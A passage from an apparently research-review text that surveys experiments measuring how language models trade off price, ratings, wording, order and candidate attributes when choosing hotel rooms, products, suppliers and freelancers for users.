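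The wording of the attributes mattered too. The prompt described the club at some length, mentioning breakfast and evening cocktails in a panoramic restaurant. When Reusens and colleagues cut this description and mentioned only access to the club, Llama's willingness to pay fell from HK$1,874 to HK$864. Averaged over both orders, the figure roughly halved for all three models. Embellishing the description of the harbour view with sunsets and the boats of famous people almost doubled what Gemini would pay for the view and more than quadrupled the figure for the other two.

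Reusens and colleagues warn that hotels could exploit this sensitivity. The club result is weaker evidence of that risk than it looks, because breakfast is worth money and a model that isn't told about it can reasonably pay less. The famous people's boats are a better test because they hardly change what the guest gets.

Three rewordings of the whole room description had little effect on Gemini's estimates and more on GPT-4o's. Llama's varied the most, and some of its estimates for the view, the club and the smartphone turned negative. Pricing the rooms in US dollars generally made less difference than rewording the description.

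### When the model knows something about the user

Reusens and colleagues then added a description of the user. One version described a business traveller whose company pays for everything and who wants the stay to be as comfortable as possible. The other described a student who wants to travel the world as cheaply as possible. The table shows the effect on willingness to pay for club access, in Hong Kong dollars and in the original order.

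| Description of the user | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Hotel guests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 | 437 (all) |
| Student | −190 | 160 | no estimate | 411 (leisure) |
| Business traveller | 9,746 | 12,730 | 92,562 | 513 (business) |

These descriptions nearly state the weights. A user who wants to travel as cheaply as possible has said that price matters most, and a user whose company pays for everything has said that it hardly matters. So the last two rows mostly show how strongly the models respond to stated priorities, and only the first row measures default weights.

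The HK$92,562 figure is so large because the formula divides by the weight given to price, which was almost zero for Gemini. It shouldn't be taken literally, since the most expensive room cost only HK$1,600 more than the cheapest and no choice tested a premium that large. Llama's HK$1,874 in the first row also exceeds that gap, so it too is an extrapolation.

Examples of a user's past choices also changed the estimates. After three examples in which the user had taken the more expensive room, willingness to pay for club access rose to 6.4 times the original figure for Llama, 8.5 times for GPT-4o and 10 times for Gemini. Three examples of the cheaper room lowered it for all three models. A single example had less consistent effects. When the user had chosen the cheaper of two very different rooms, willingness to pay fell for every attribute with Llama and Gemini, but rose with GPT-4o for everything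 except the minibar.

In some conditions, the method broke down:

- With the student description, Gemini took the cheaper room every time. This rule predicts its choices perfectly, but it gives no information about how Gemini values the other attributes.
- GPT-4o and Llama chose the cheaper room for the student in more than 95 per cent of the dilemmas. The few remaining choices produced odd estimates, such as Llama's −HK$190 for club access.
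- When the business traveller had also taken the expensive room three times before, Gemini's price coefficient changed sign, as if a higher price were itself an attraction. Dividing by that coefficient gives meaningless amounts.
- Four smaller models (Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Haiku) did not give usable estimates even in the main experiments. Among the problems were choices that the attributes barely explained, a strong preference for the first option and price coefficients with the wrong sign.

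Reusens and colleagues conclude that larger models generally have a meaningful willingness to pay, but they left the smaller models out of their results and reported only models for which the method had worked.

### Checking that there is a weight to measure

A logit model will usually return coefficients even if the attributes had little to do with the choices. Reusens and colleagues therefore report pseudo-R², a measure of fit. It is 0 when the attributes explain nothing beyond a general leaning towards A or B, and 1 when they predict every choice perfectly. Llama scored 0.63, GPT-4o 0.80 and Gemini 0.92. But these scores come from the same choices that produced the coefficients, and some of those choices were easy to predict. In about 19 per cent of randomly paired rooms, one room is better on at least one attribute and worse on none (if a higher floor counts as better), so any sensible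 set of weights predicts the same answer.

A stricter test is to predict choices that were not used to fit the weights. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems* (Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to plans for a hospital emergency department, where opening a minor injuries unit for more hours a week reduces waiting times but needs more staff. Two small models, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B, chose between pairs of plans drawn from a set of eleven, none of which dominated another. Each model played a patient, a physician and an operations manager. Boresta and colleagues fitted the weights on 24 pairs and tested them on the other 31.

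For the 9B model, the fitted formula correctly predicted between 86 and 90 per cent of the new choices, the same share as the rule "always pick option 1". For the patient and the physician, the 95 per cent interval for the weight on waiting time ran from 0 to 1. Boresta and colleagues added five pairs in which one plan was better on both criteria. The 9B model picked the worse plan in 6 of 30 of these choices, each time because the better plan was listed second.

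The 27B model made no such mistakes. But when there was a real tradeoff, it picked the first option in 69 to 82 per cent of cases, depending on the role. Waiting times and opening hours clearly improved the predictions for the patient and the operations manager, but not for the physician. So a model can reliably recognise a dominant option and still decide many tradeoffs by the order of the options.

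Even the best of these estimates was imprecise. In the role of operations manager, the 27B model put a weight of 0.64 on waiting time, with both criteria scaled to their ranges across the plans. In hours and minutes, this means it would open the unit for about seven and a half more hours a week to cut the average wait by one minute. The 95 per cent interval for the weight, 0.58 to 0.80, corresponds to about 6 to 17 hours. Both models ran in compressed form with reasoning switched off, so larger models may well do better.

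### Litmus tests

In *EconEvals*, Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026) put a model in a situation with two conflicting goals and compute a litmus score, a number that places its choices between the two goals. They also publish a reliability score, which measures how consistent the choices are, and a competency score, which measures whether the model can pursue a single goal when told to.

In the patience test, the model chooses for a user between $100 now and a larger sum in one month, six months, one year or five years. For the one-year delay, the larger sum takes every whole-dollar value from $101 to $120. Fish and colleagues ask each question 20 times, swapping the order of the options half the time, and require the model to explain its choice.

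A user with an annual interest rate of r, compounded continuously, is indifferent between $100 now and X dollars after T years when

$$X = 100\,e^{rT}$$

At 5 per cent, $100 now is equivalent to $105.13 after one year or $128.40 after five. A perfectly consistent model with this rate would take the $100 whenever the later sum was below the equivalent amount and wait whenever it was above. On a graph of how often it waits against the later sum, its choices would form a single step from 0 to 100 per cent. Real models produce a more ragged curve. Fish and colleagues try many interest rates and use the one whose steps lie closest to the model's curves as the litmus score. The reliability score is 1 minus the average distance between curve and step, so a model that chose either option with equal probability would score about 0.5.

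To measure competency, researchers tell the model which interest rate the user wants and offer it sums close to the point of indifference. The score is the share of correct choices.

The second test makes a model trade off efficiency and equality. Over 30 rounds, the model assigns four tasks to four workers, who differ in productivity by a factor of up to 19. Pay depends only on the size of the task, while the company's revenue also depends on the worker's productivity. Giving the biggest tasks to the most productive workers maximises revenue but leaves the others badly paid. Equalising pay costs about 30 per cent of the highest possible revenue. The prompt gives the model two goals, maximising revenue and minimising differences in total pay, but no instructions for weighing them.

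Each run produces a point P with two coordinates, total revenue and the gap in pay between the best-paid and worst-paid workers. The most equal allocation gives another point, and the most efficient one a third. The litmus score is

$$s = \frac{\langle P_{\text{equal}} - P,\; P_{\text{equal}} - P_{\text{efficient}} \rangle}{\lVert P_{\text{equal}} - P_{\text{efficient}} \rVert^2}$$

The angle brackets stand for the dot product, which multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results. Geometrically, a line runs from the most equal allocation to the most efficient one, and the score is how far along it a perpendicular from P lands. A score of 0 means full equality and 1 means full efficiency. Fish and colleagues cut off anything outside that range.

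In this set-up, the most equal allocation earns 72,000 with no pay gap. The most efficient one earns about 104,000 with a pay gap of about 3,300, based on a rough calculation from the settings. A model that earned 80,000 with a pay gap of 800 would score 0.25. If the pay gap were 2,000 instead, the score would still be 0.25, because revenue varies about ten times as much as the pay gap. The score is therefore close to the share of the available extra revenue that the model earned.

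A low score therefore doesn't prove that a model favors equality, because a model that assigned tasks at random would earn 72,000 on average and also score near 0. The competency score helps distinguish the two. To compute it, Fish and colleagues give the model one goal at a time, compare each result with the best possible one, and average the two comparisons.

The reliability score for this test is 1 minus the standard deviation of the litmus scores over 18 runs. It shows variation that an average can hide. Claude 4.1 Opus usually favored equality but sometimes favored efficiency, with every run scoring either below 0.4 or above 0.8. Its reliability score was therefore only 0.65, although its competency score was 0.97. Its average litmus score of 0.19 would, on its own, suggest a steady preference for equality.

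In a smaller test of whether two pricing agents collude, Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved fairly consistently, with a reliability score of 0.82, but failed to find the most profitable price in all three of its competency runs. Its prices may therefore reflect poor skill at pricing more than a leaning towards competition or collusion.

The table gives the results for all 16 models. The brackets contain competency and then reliability.

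| Model | Equality (0) to efficiency (1) | Patience: implied annual interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.16 (0.95, 0.91) | 11.4% (0.97, 0.80) |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.06 (0.98, 0.92) | 6.9% (0.98, 0.87) |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 0.19 (0.97, 0.65) | 7.5% (0.99, 0.88) |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.17 (0.97, 0.67) | 5.5% (0.98, 0.82) |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.10 (0.97, 0.80) | 6.8% (0.99, 0.91) |
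| Claude 4.5 Opus | 0.01 (0.98, 0.98) | 5.3% (1.00, 0.95) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.33 (0.71, 0.74) | 7.4% (not tested, 0.75) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.03 (0.95, 0.95) | 4.9% (0.94, 0.90) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.23 (0.97, 0.82) | 5.4% (1.00, 0.95) |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.69 (0.98, 0.89) | 11.3% (1.00, 0.84) |
| GPT-4o | 0.07 (0.92, 0.88) | 6.7% (0.98, 0.87) |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.00 (0.95, 0.99) | 4.1% (0.97, 0.94) |
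| o4-mini | 0.07 (0.97, 0.94) | 3.9% (1.00, 0.94) |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.21 (0.97, 0.84) | 3.8% (1.00, 0.95) |
| GPT-5 | 0.23 (0.98, 0.77) | 4.9% (1.00, 0.98) |
| Grok 3 Beta | 0.03 (0.95, 0.96) | 5.9% (0.97, 0.88) |

Fifteen of the 16 models leaned towards equality, most of them heavily. The exception was Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which scored 0.69. Its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.23, so a company that switched to the newer version could have got quite different task assignments from the same instructions. All 16 models date from 2025 or earlier, and their successors may differ from them just as much.

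Gemini 3 Pro Preview was also the least patient model for delays of up to a year. Its implied interest rate for a one-month delay was 24.8 per cent, against 5.4 per cent for GPT-5. At these rates, $100 now is equivalent to $102.09 in a month for Gemini and $100.45 for GPT-5. In one of its 20 answers to the largest one-month offer, Gemini turned down $105, partly because the extra $5 would not be worth the trouble of keeping track of the payment for most users. A fixed amount of trouble raises the implied rate less over longer delays, and Gemini's rate does fall to 9.0 per cent for five years. Its overall score of 11.3 per cent may therefore reflect both impatience and an allowance for hassle.

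### How far litmus scores carry over

Fish and colleagues tested whether small changes to the prompt affect the patience score by giving the user one of 36 names and repeating the test on six models with a single delay. Differences between models accounted for 97.9 per cent of the variation in the scores, and the names had no significant effect overall, though Gemini 3 Pro Preview's average rate was slightly higher for women's names (13.0 per cent) than for men's (12.3 per cent). But adding a name is a mild change. When the hotel study changed the descriptions of the options themselves, some of its estimates changed a lot.

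Fish and colleagues also compared their results with ModelSlant, a project in which Americans rated the political slant of models' answers. Developers whose models leaned more towards equality in the task test also had models that raters saw as more slanted towards the Democratic Party. An OpenAI study from October 2025 fits the same pattern. It found less political bias in the GPT-5 series than in earlier OpenAI models, and GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini also lean less towards equality than their predecessors.

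This is encouraging, but the ModelSlant comparison covers only four developers, which differ in many other ways. Fish and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and recommend using litmus scores mainly to rank models. They don't conclude from the 0.69 that Gemini 3 Pro Preview would put efficiency first everywhere.

### What the estimates can miss

The hotel prompt allowed only "A" or "B", so a model couldn't ask about the budget or state an assumption. It might have done so if the prompt had allowed it, as GPT-6.1-sol usually did when it judged real chatbot answers. The hotel figures show which tradeoff a model makes when it has to choose, but they don't measure how often it would choose without asking.

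Another problem is that changing one attribute can change what the model assumes about others. *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (Gui and Toubia, 2023) had GPT-4o-mini play a shopper in a grocery store and changed only the price of a product. When the price was higher, the model also assumed that the product would keep longer, that the shopper had paid more for it last time, and that a competing product cost more. Its simulated purchases rose and then fell as the price went up, whereas people in a survey bought less at higher prices.

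A factorial design makes price independent of the listed attributes, but not of unlisted ones that a model infers from the price. For instance, a model might infer that a room for HK$3,200 is larger or quieter. The high price would then count less against the room, which shrinks the price coefficient and raises the estimated willingness to pay for every attribute. This could partly explain the large estimates in the hotel study, though Reusens and colleagues did not test for it.

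Adding the missing details to the prompt can create a new distortion. When Gui and Toubia fixed the price of a competing product in the prompt, that price determined the decision, and simulated shoppers bought Coca-Cola only if it cost no more than the competitor. Telling the model that the price was random worked better, and improved predictions of people's purchases for every model they tried. A study of default weights could do the same, but the prompt would then reveal the experiment, and the model might choose differently than it would for a real customer.

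The logit models above also assume that each attribute adds a fixed amount of value, but people don't always choose that way. A survey of guests at a Hong Kong hotel, *Asymmetric preference in hotel room choice and implications on revenue management* (2016), found that improvements and deteriorations needed separate coefficients. A language model might also depart from the assumption by following a cut-off rule. If it rejected every non-refundable room, the formula would give a very high willingness to pay for free cancellation, wrongly implying that a large enough discount would change the model's choice. Researchers can look for such rules by checking whether the model ever picks a non-refundable room and whether the estimate changes when they widen the price range.

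Random menus also differ from real ones. They can offer a 26th-floor room with a harbour view and club access for HK$1,600 next to a basic room for HK$3,200. In a real hotel, better rooms usually cost more, so more choices are close, and position and wording influence close choices more.

### What a comparison with people shows

GPT-4o's willingness to pay for club access was HK$1,349, about three times the hotel guests' HK$437. Reusens and colleagues treat this as a difference between the two, not as a mistake by the model. The guests' figure is an average from a single hotel, published in 2015 (about HK$515 after inflation). Masiero and colleagues found that business and leisure travellers valued the attributes differently, as did first-time and returning visitors. A user who wants breakfast and cocktails might be happy to pay HK$1,349 for them.

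If GPT-4o booked a room that cost HK$1,000 more and differed only in having club access, a user whose tastes match the average guest's would be HK$563 worse off. But the model had no information about the user, and researchers can't tell from the survey average what a particular user prefers. To show that the model made an error, they would need that person's own weights, which they could estimate by having the person make some of the same 240 choices.

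## Choosing products, services and vendors

In the hotel study, models chose between two rooms at a time and could answer only with a single letter. Shopping experiments are closer to ordinary use. The model gets a page of products and a request that specifies only the type of product to buy, and it has to pick one.

### A mock shop with eight products

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) tests which products models choose in ACES, an online shop built for the study. A page shows eight real products from one category, such as fitness watches or washing machines, in two rows of four. According to the prompt, the customer has no particular requirements, and the model should choose something that would suit a typical person.

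Allouah and colleagues generated 500 versions of the page for each of eight categories. They shuffled the products, varied prices, ratings and numbers of reviews, and attached labels such as "Sponsored" or "Overall Pick", all at random. Then they fitted a logit model like the one in the hotel study, with eight options and separate terms for position on the page. It uses the logarithm of the price, so its tradeoffs come out as percentages. A rating increase of 0.1 stars makes up for a price increase of a fraction g when

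$$0.1\,\beta_{\text{rating}} = |\beta_{\text{price}}|\,\ln(1+g) \quad\Rightarrow\quad g = e^{\,0.1\,\beta_{\text{rating}}/|\beta_{\text{price}}|} - 1$$

For Claude Sonnet 4, the coefficients are 4.913 for rating and −1.623 for price, which gives a g of about 0.35, so an extra tenth of a star offsets a price rise of about 35 per cent. The table shows the price rises that other changes offset, calculated from the published coefficients.

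| Change to a listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 35% | 67% | 28% |
| Twice as many reviews | 19% | 37% | 17% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 92% | 65% | 138% |
| Top row instead of bottom row | 113% | 91% | 17% |

All three models favoured lower prices, higher ratings and more reviews. Relative to price, GPT-4.1 gave ratings and reviews about twice as much weight as the other two did. The effect of the "Overall Pick" label is harder to interpret as a weight on a criterion, because the label shows which product the shop recommends but not why. A "Sponsored" label slightly lowered the chance that a model would buy a product, for example from 10 per cent to between 8 and 9 per cent.

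The bottom row of the table shows an order effect. Shuffling the options keeps it from distorting the estimates for price and ratings, but it can still decide a particular purchase. For Claude and GPT-4.1, being in the top row influenced the choice more than an extra tenth of a star in the rating did. GPT-4.1 favoured the first column, Claude the middle two and Gemini the right. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference.

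Some choices were mistakes. When eight products were identical except that one was rated 0.1 stars higher, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose the higher-rated product 29 per cent of the time and GPT-4.1 failed 15 per cent of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash always chose it.

When only the positions of the original listings were shuffled, Claude bought the same Fitbit 45 per cent of the time, and the other two models did so about 25 per cent of the time. A routine update, in which Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, also shifted the products' market shares substantially, and the model went from preferring the bottom row to preferring the top one. All three models now have successors, which may make different tradeoffs.

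### Ratings first, then price

In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) ran more than 80,000 trials on 17 models. Each trial offered two products from the same category in separate browser tabs, and the model had to put one in the shopping cart. In the main experiment, prices differed by at most 50 per cent and ratings by at most 10 points out of 100. The user stated no preferences.

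The table shows, in percentage points, how much each feature changed the probability that a model chose a product. A negative number in the last two columns means the model leaned towards the product it viewed second.

| Chooser | Higher rating | Lower price | Lower price, equal ratings | Viewed first | Viewed first, equal ratings and prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 62 | 25 | 76 | 17 | −5 |
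| o3 | 78 | 15 | 83 | 13 | −4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 65 | 30 | 93 | 5 | −13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49 | 34 | 75 | −2 | −47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 47 | 33 | 20 | −9 | −24 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 3 | −1 | 1 | 89 | 93 |
| People | 5 | 9 | not tested | 4 | not tested |

A higher rating raised the probability of a purchase by more than 30 percentage points for 14 of the 17 models. When Cherep and colleagues used new pairs of products with equal ratings, the effect of a lower price grew sharply for most models, though not for Claude Sonnet 4.

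This growth could occur even if the models put no more weight on price, because once two products have the same rating, price is one of the few differences left and even a small weight on it can settle the choice. Cherep and colleagues suspect that the models follow a stricter rule, comparing ratings first and turning to price when the ratings are equal. In a separate test, they varied the size of the gaps and found that even doubling the price had only a modest effect on choices. If a model responds mainly to which product is cheaper and not to how much cheaper it is, an exchange rate between stars and dollars doesn't accurately describe how it chooses.

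The order of the products often had a stronger effect when they were similar. Order had almost no effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices in the main experiment, but the model strongly favoured the second product when ratings and prices were equal. GPT-4.1 Nano chose the first product almost every time, so its choices reveal almost nothing about how it weighs product attributes by default.

The human figures come from 30 people who made 50 choices each. Cherep and colleagues conclude that models are far more sensitive to these features than people are. But averaging over people can hide strong preferences. If half look for bargains and half distrust cheap products, the average effect of price is close to zero even though everyone cares about it. The comparison shows that a model leans one way more consistently than a group of people does.

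Stating a preference drastically changed the models' choices. When told that the user was on a tight budget, they chose largely by price and gave up other advantages for a cheaper option.

### Popularity, endorsements and wording

Sellers can also write their own endorsements. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) measured how much these endorsements are worth to a model. The researchers showed it two closely matched pairs of headphones, added a sentence to one description, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. Each product appeared first in half the trials.

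GPT-4o accepted a price premium of 21 per cent for a product described as the best-selling model with over 100,000 customers, and 20 per cent for one recommended by audio experts. It accepted less than 2 per cent for "Only a few left in stock". These premiums may partly reflect a concern for quality, since a customer might reasonably pay more for expert approval. But quality can't explain why GPT-4o also accepted a 22 per cent premium for headphones that "9 out of 10 buyers" keep over a pair that 1 in 10 buyers returns, because the two descriptions mean the same thing.

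A large premium can also mean that price has little effect on a model's choices. Amazon's Nova Micro chose the more expensive of two identical products 44 per cent of the time when it cost 10 per cent more. Buecheler and colleagues therefore advise against comparing premiums across models without checking price sensitivity. Order effects expressed as a share of price need the same check. Being listed first was worth at most 3.2 per cent of the price for the price-sensitive models, 14 per cent for GPT-4o mini and more than 80 per cent for Nova Micro.

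### Everyday tasks in 2024

Some purchases depend on values that star ratings don't capture. In 2024, Arunasalam and colleagues gave 30 everyday tasks, including the battery purchase described earlier, to six models and 100 American crowdworkers. All six models' answers differed significantly from the crowdworkers' on 21 of the tasks, and at least some of the models differed from one another on 27.

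One task was to buy a fruit basket for $50 at a farmers' market or $45 at a chain store. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the farmers' market every time, as did 76 per cent of the people, but none of the other five models chose it more than 5 per cent of the time. Those five had always paid 20 per cent extra for privacy when they bought the battery, so they didn't always prefer the cheaper option, and they seemed to value privacy more than local shops. The order effects mentioned earlier may explain part of the contrast.

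A tipping task avoids that problem because the model calculates a restaurant bill instead of choosing from a list. People added an average tip of 19.1 per cent. Gemini 1.5 Pro came close with 18.9 per cent, while GPT-4o added 13.1 per cent and GPT-3.5 added 9.0 per cent. The original prompt didn't name a country. Specifying the United States raised the models' tips slightly, but they stayed below the customary 20 per cent.

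The count of 21 tasks overstates how often the models went against what most people wanted. The statistical tests compared the whole spread of answers, so a model that always gave the most popular answer could still differ significantly from people. This happened with the battery, where all the models chose what most people chose. Arunasalam and colleagues don't recommend copying the spread. They want an assistant to find out whether its user would buy the greener product, not to buy it 60 per cent of the time if 60 per cent of people would.

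All six models are now at least two years old, so the percentages are a record of how models behaved in 2024.

### The price of an hour's wait

Choosing a service often means trading money against comfort. Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025), in *Cash or Comfort?*, asked six models to accept or decline offers for a user who relied on them for every decision. In one scenario, the user has arrived for an appointment, has no other commitments that day, and can get part of the price back by waiting. Other scenarios involved a walk to a new location, a delayed food delivery and a painful but harmless electric shock. Cedro and colleagues varied the payment from €0.10 to €1,000 and estimated the amount at which each model accepted half the time.

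| Model | Wait 60 minutes | Walk 5 km | Wait 60 minutes for food | Shock at 50% of pain tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | €0.20 | €2.57 | €2.15 | €1.86 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | €0.96 | €1.64 | €4.19 | €1.07 |
| DeepSeek V3 | €1.82 | €4.03 | €5.93 | €1.33 |
| GPT-4o | €5.32 | €22.25 | €23.18 | €148.74 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | €7.95 | €2.84 | under €0.10 | over €1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | €11.09 | €8.57 | €52.47 | €4.77 |

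Claude's price for an hour in the waiting room was 55 times Gemini's. No single preference for comfort over money explains the prices in the table, because Mixtral would accept less than ten cents to leave the user hungry for an hour but refused €1,000 for the shock.

Wording affected the answers considerably, even though a yes-or-no question has no list of options to reorder. When the user described the waiting-room offer in the first person, GPT-4o's price fell from €5.32 to €2.49, while Gemini's rose from €0.20 to €1.19. Asking Mixtral to reason before answering lowered its price from €7.95 to €0.55. Llama's price was more than €1,000 in Chinese.

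In at least one scenario, every model was also reluctant to accept money for no inconvenience, even though accepting had no stated downside. When asked why, models often called the offer suspicious. People distrust free money too, so a refusal may reflect a suspected catch rather than how much the model values comfort.

### Treats and routine purchases

More recent models also change their choices when a purchase sounds like a treat. In September 2026, *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov) tested 12 models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The models chose between standard and premium versions of everyday products, with each pair shown in both orders. In the neutral condition, the user only stated the product they needed, such as "I need a chef's knife". In the other conditions, the user added a remark that suggested either enjoyment or practicality, such as saying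 that the purchase was a treat after earning a small reward, or that it was an ordinary purchase for no special reason.

On average, models chose the premium version more than twice as often when the remark suggested enjoyment as when it suggested practicality. When the remark was neutral, as with a customer who merely needs a knife, the premium share was much closer to the enjoyment result than to the practicality result, with a gap 2.8 times smaller. The default therefore leans towards quality, at least when the higher price comes with a description of better quality.

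In some of the remarks, the user comes close to saying how much a criterion matters. A user who wants to replace something "without overpaying" has said that price matters. Paying with a gift card instead of from a bank account reveals much less about the user's priorities, and it raised the premium share by only 36 per cent, compared with 248 per cent for the treat.

It would be natural to assume that an enjoyment remark makes a model weigh quality more and price less. To test this, Sun and colleagues varied price and quality separately and fitted a formula for how strongly a model leaned towards the premium version. In simplified form, it is

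$$\ell = \beta_H H + \beta_R \ln r + \beta_{HR}\,H \ln r + \dots$$

H is 1 for an enjoyment remark and 0 for a practical one. In the price test, r is the factor by which the premium price rises, and in the quality test it is the ratio of the two quality scores. β_H measures a change in the lean that doesn't depend on r, while β_HR measures a change in the weight on price or quality, which makes the model respond more or less strongly to the same difference.

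Both weights changed as expected in only 26 per cent of the combinations of model and type of remark. In 12 per cent, both moved the wrong way, and in the remaining 62 per cent only one moved as expected. (This analysis covers ten models, because GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash don't expose the scores it needs.) So a remark about enjoyment reliably makes a model more likely to recommend the premium product, but often doesn't make it less sensitive to the price. A manager who calls a purchase routine will probably get a cheaper recommendation, but can't count on the model to compare prices more carefully.

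Earlier purchases in the same conversation can have a similar effect. Sun and colleagues gave seven open-weight models eight shopping questions before a neutral one. When all eight suggested enjoyment, the models chose the premium version 74 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent when all eight suggested practicality.

### Choosing suppliers

Professional buyers have long considered more than price. In *Ex Ante Estimation of Payable Relief and Compensation Timing for Supplier Selection*, Esteva de la Rosa and Deshmukh (2026) trace research on buyers' criteria back to an early survey by Dickson, which found that quality, delivery, past performance, warranties, capacity, price, technical capability and financial position all influenced their choices. A later review by Weber, Current and Benton found that cost, quality and delivery dominated, and researchers have since added environmental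 criteria.

A company buying something for the first time may also lack criteria. According to *Managing risks in supplier selection and order allocation*, its buyers then have to choose and assess new criteria, often through extensive interaction. A model that ranks three vendors in a single reply skips this work.

No published experiment appears to have asked language models to rank suppliers without stated criteria and then estimated how much weight they give to each criterion, such as cost or safety. The freight simulation in *When Shippers Become Algorithms* comes closest, but each simulated customer has a stated priority, such as cost, reliability or a balance of several criteria. In one simulated market, the models converged on the cheapest of the highly reliable established carriers. That carrier would win under a wide range of weights, so the models' agreement is little evidence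 of how they trade cost against reliability. Shuffling the list of carriers had no clear effect on how concentrated the choices became, though with five runs per condition, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

Other supplier tests have a correct answer. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), the right supplier is the cheapest one that can deliver within a time limit, which the model has to find out. *One for All* (Wang, Zhang and Mu, 2025) compared models' grades for suppliers with those from a standard method, which gave profit margin 56.5 per cent of the weight and delivery 26.2 per cent. GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Sonnet often disagreed with the method, but a wrong grade doesn't show which weights a model used instead.

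Another approach is to ask a model for weights directly. In *SCSimulator* (2026), a tool for finding supply-chain partners, the model plays a company manager and assigns each feature a weight before the search. Boresta and colleagues describe a procedure in which several copies of a model propose weights. Software then discards outliers and moves the rest towards the average until they agree. Asking for weights directly makes them visible and easy to correct, but agreement among copies of the same model is no evidence that the weights match the company's priorities.

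A vendor's name can also influence a recommendation. *Telling an LLM who made it changes which vendor it recommends*, a blog post, describes more than 5,000 trials in which a procurement assistant compared proposals from four AI companies. The proposals differed only in the company's name, and their order rotated. A consistent preference in such a test can't come from how the model weighs price or performance.

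The shopping experiments suggest that when a manager asks for a ranking of vendors, a model will probably count a high price against a vendor and good ratings in its favour. Another model may rank the same vendors differently, and the order in which they are listed can matter when they are closely matched. The experiments don't show how much extra a model would pay for safety, because none of them varied a safety record, and a tenth of a star for headphones can't be converted into a number of workplace accidents. A model might reject an unsafe vendor however large the saving, because such a vendor can injure people who had no part in the purchase and expose the company to legal claims.

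Researchers could fill this gap with Buecheler and colleagues' method by describing two vendors that differ only in their safety records, then raising the price of the safer one.

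## Choosing among job candidates and people in need

A job advert contains more criteria than most shopping requests. A client looking for a programmer might ask for five years of experience, a particular framework and a rate of €400 a day, but will rarely say how much each one matters. Hiring also differs from shopping because the applicants have a stake in the result.

### How one model scored freelancers

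Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, estimated such weights with a factorial design. All five authors work for Malt, the European freelance marketplace they studied. They created 10,800 fictional software developers by varying skills, experience, daily rate, reputation on the platform, working arrangements, past employers, education and first name. They paired each developer with 16 project briefs and asked Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model the marketplace used, to rate the probability of hiring from 0 to 10. The model rated each of the 172,800 pairs three times, and its three ratings differed for only 2.5 per cent of pairs.

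A linear regression then estimated the effect of each attribute. The table compares candidates with a reference candidate who fully fits the brief and is a man with a European name, a master's degree and a strong reputation.

| Difference from the reference candidate | Change in score |
|---|---|
| One year of experience instead of five | −2.25 |
| No reputation on the platform | −1.2 |
| Distant skills | −0.7 |
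| Only one completed project, no badge | −0.56 |
| Prefers remote work when the client requires presence | −0.5 |
| Daily rate above or below the budget | −0.3 to −0.6 |
| Closely related skills | −0.3 |
| Nine years of experience instead of five | +0.07 |
| Bachelor's degree | −0.06 |

A developer with distant skills, a preference for remote work and a rate €100 over budget would lose at most 1.8 points, less than an otherwise perfect match would lose for having only one year of experience. But these penalties depend on the range that each attribute covered. The distant skill was Angular, a framework for the programming languages the client wanted, so a developer who knew neither language might have lost much more than 0.7 points.

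The regression had an R² of 0.90, meaning that a weighted sum accounts for 90 per cent of the variation in the scores. Hoffmann and colleagues present the formula only as a convenient summary, and the close fit doesn't prove that Gemini adds up weights internally. It also doesn't show that the formula can separate similar candidates. The published figures imply that experience alone accounts for roughly two-thirds of the variation, because a third of the developers had too little experience and each lost 2.25 points. They also imply that the formula typically misses a score by about 0.4 points, more than the penalty for having closely related skills instead of the right ones.

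More surprisingly, Gemini rated developers lower if they charged €300 a day when the client's budget was €400, even though hiring them would save the client money. Its explanations described a low rate as a possible sign of limited experience. The profile already stated the developer's experience, so the model was using the rate as a sign of something beyond that. The rate may be such a sign, but a freelancer might also charge less to win a first project or because they need the money.

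For Gemini, a higher rate helps a candidate below the budget and hurts one above it, so its weights cannot be expressed as a willingness to pay the way the hotel study's were. The wording of the question may also have contributed to this pattern, since a prediction of whom clients will hire can include their prejudices about cheap freelancers, which advice on whom to hire need not include.

### Equal averages, unequal weights

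Gemini's average scores hardly depended on the candidate's name. A woman's name added 0.002 points and an Arabic man's name added 0.001, and neither effect was statistically significant. But a model can weigh the same attribute differently for different people even when their average scores are nearly equal.

Gemini scored a candidate who met every requirement 0.026 points lower with an Arabic name than with a European one. It reduced the penalty for missing experience by 0.071 points for Arabic names, so a candidate who lacked only experience scored 0.045 points higher with an Arabic name. It increased the penalty for having no reputation by 0.068 points, so a newcomer to the platform who was otherwise perfect scored 0.094 points lower with an Arabic name. Across all the profiles, advantages and disadvantages like these cancelled out.

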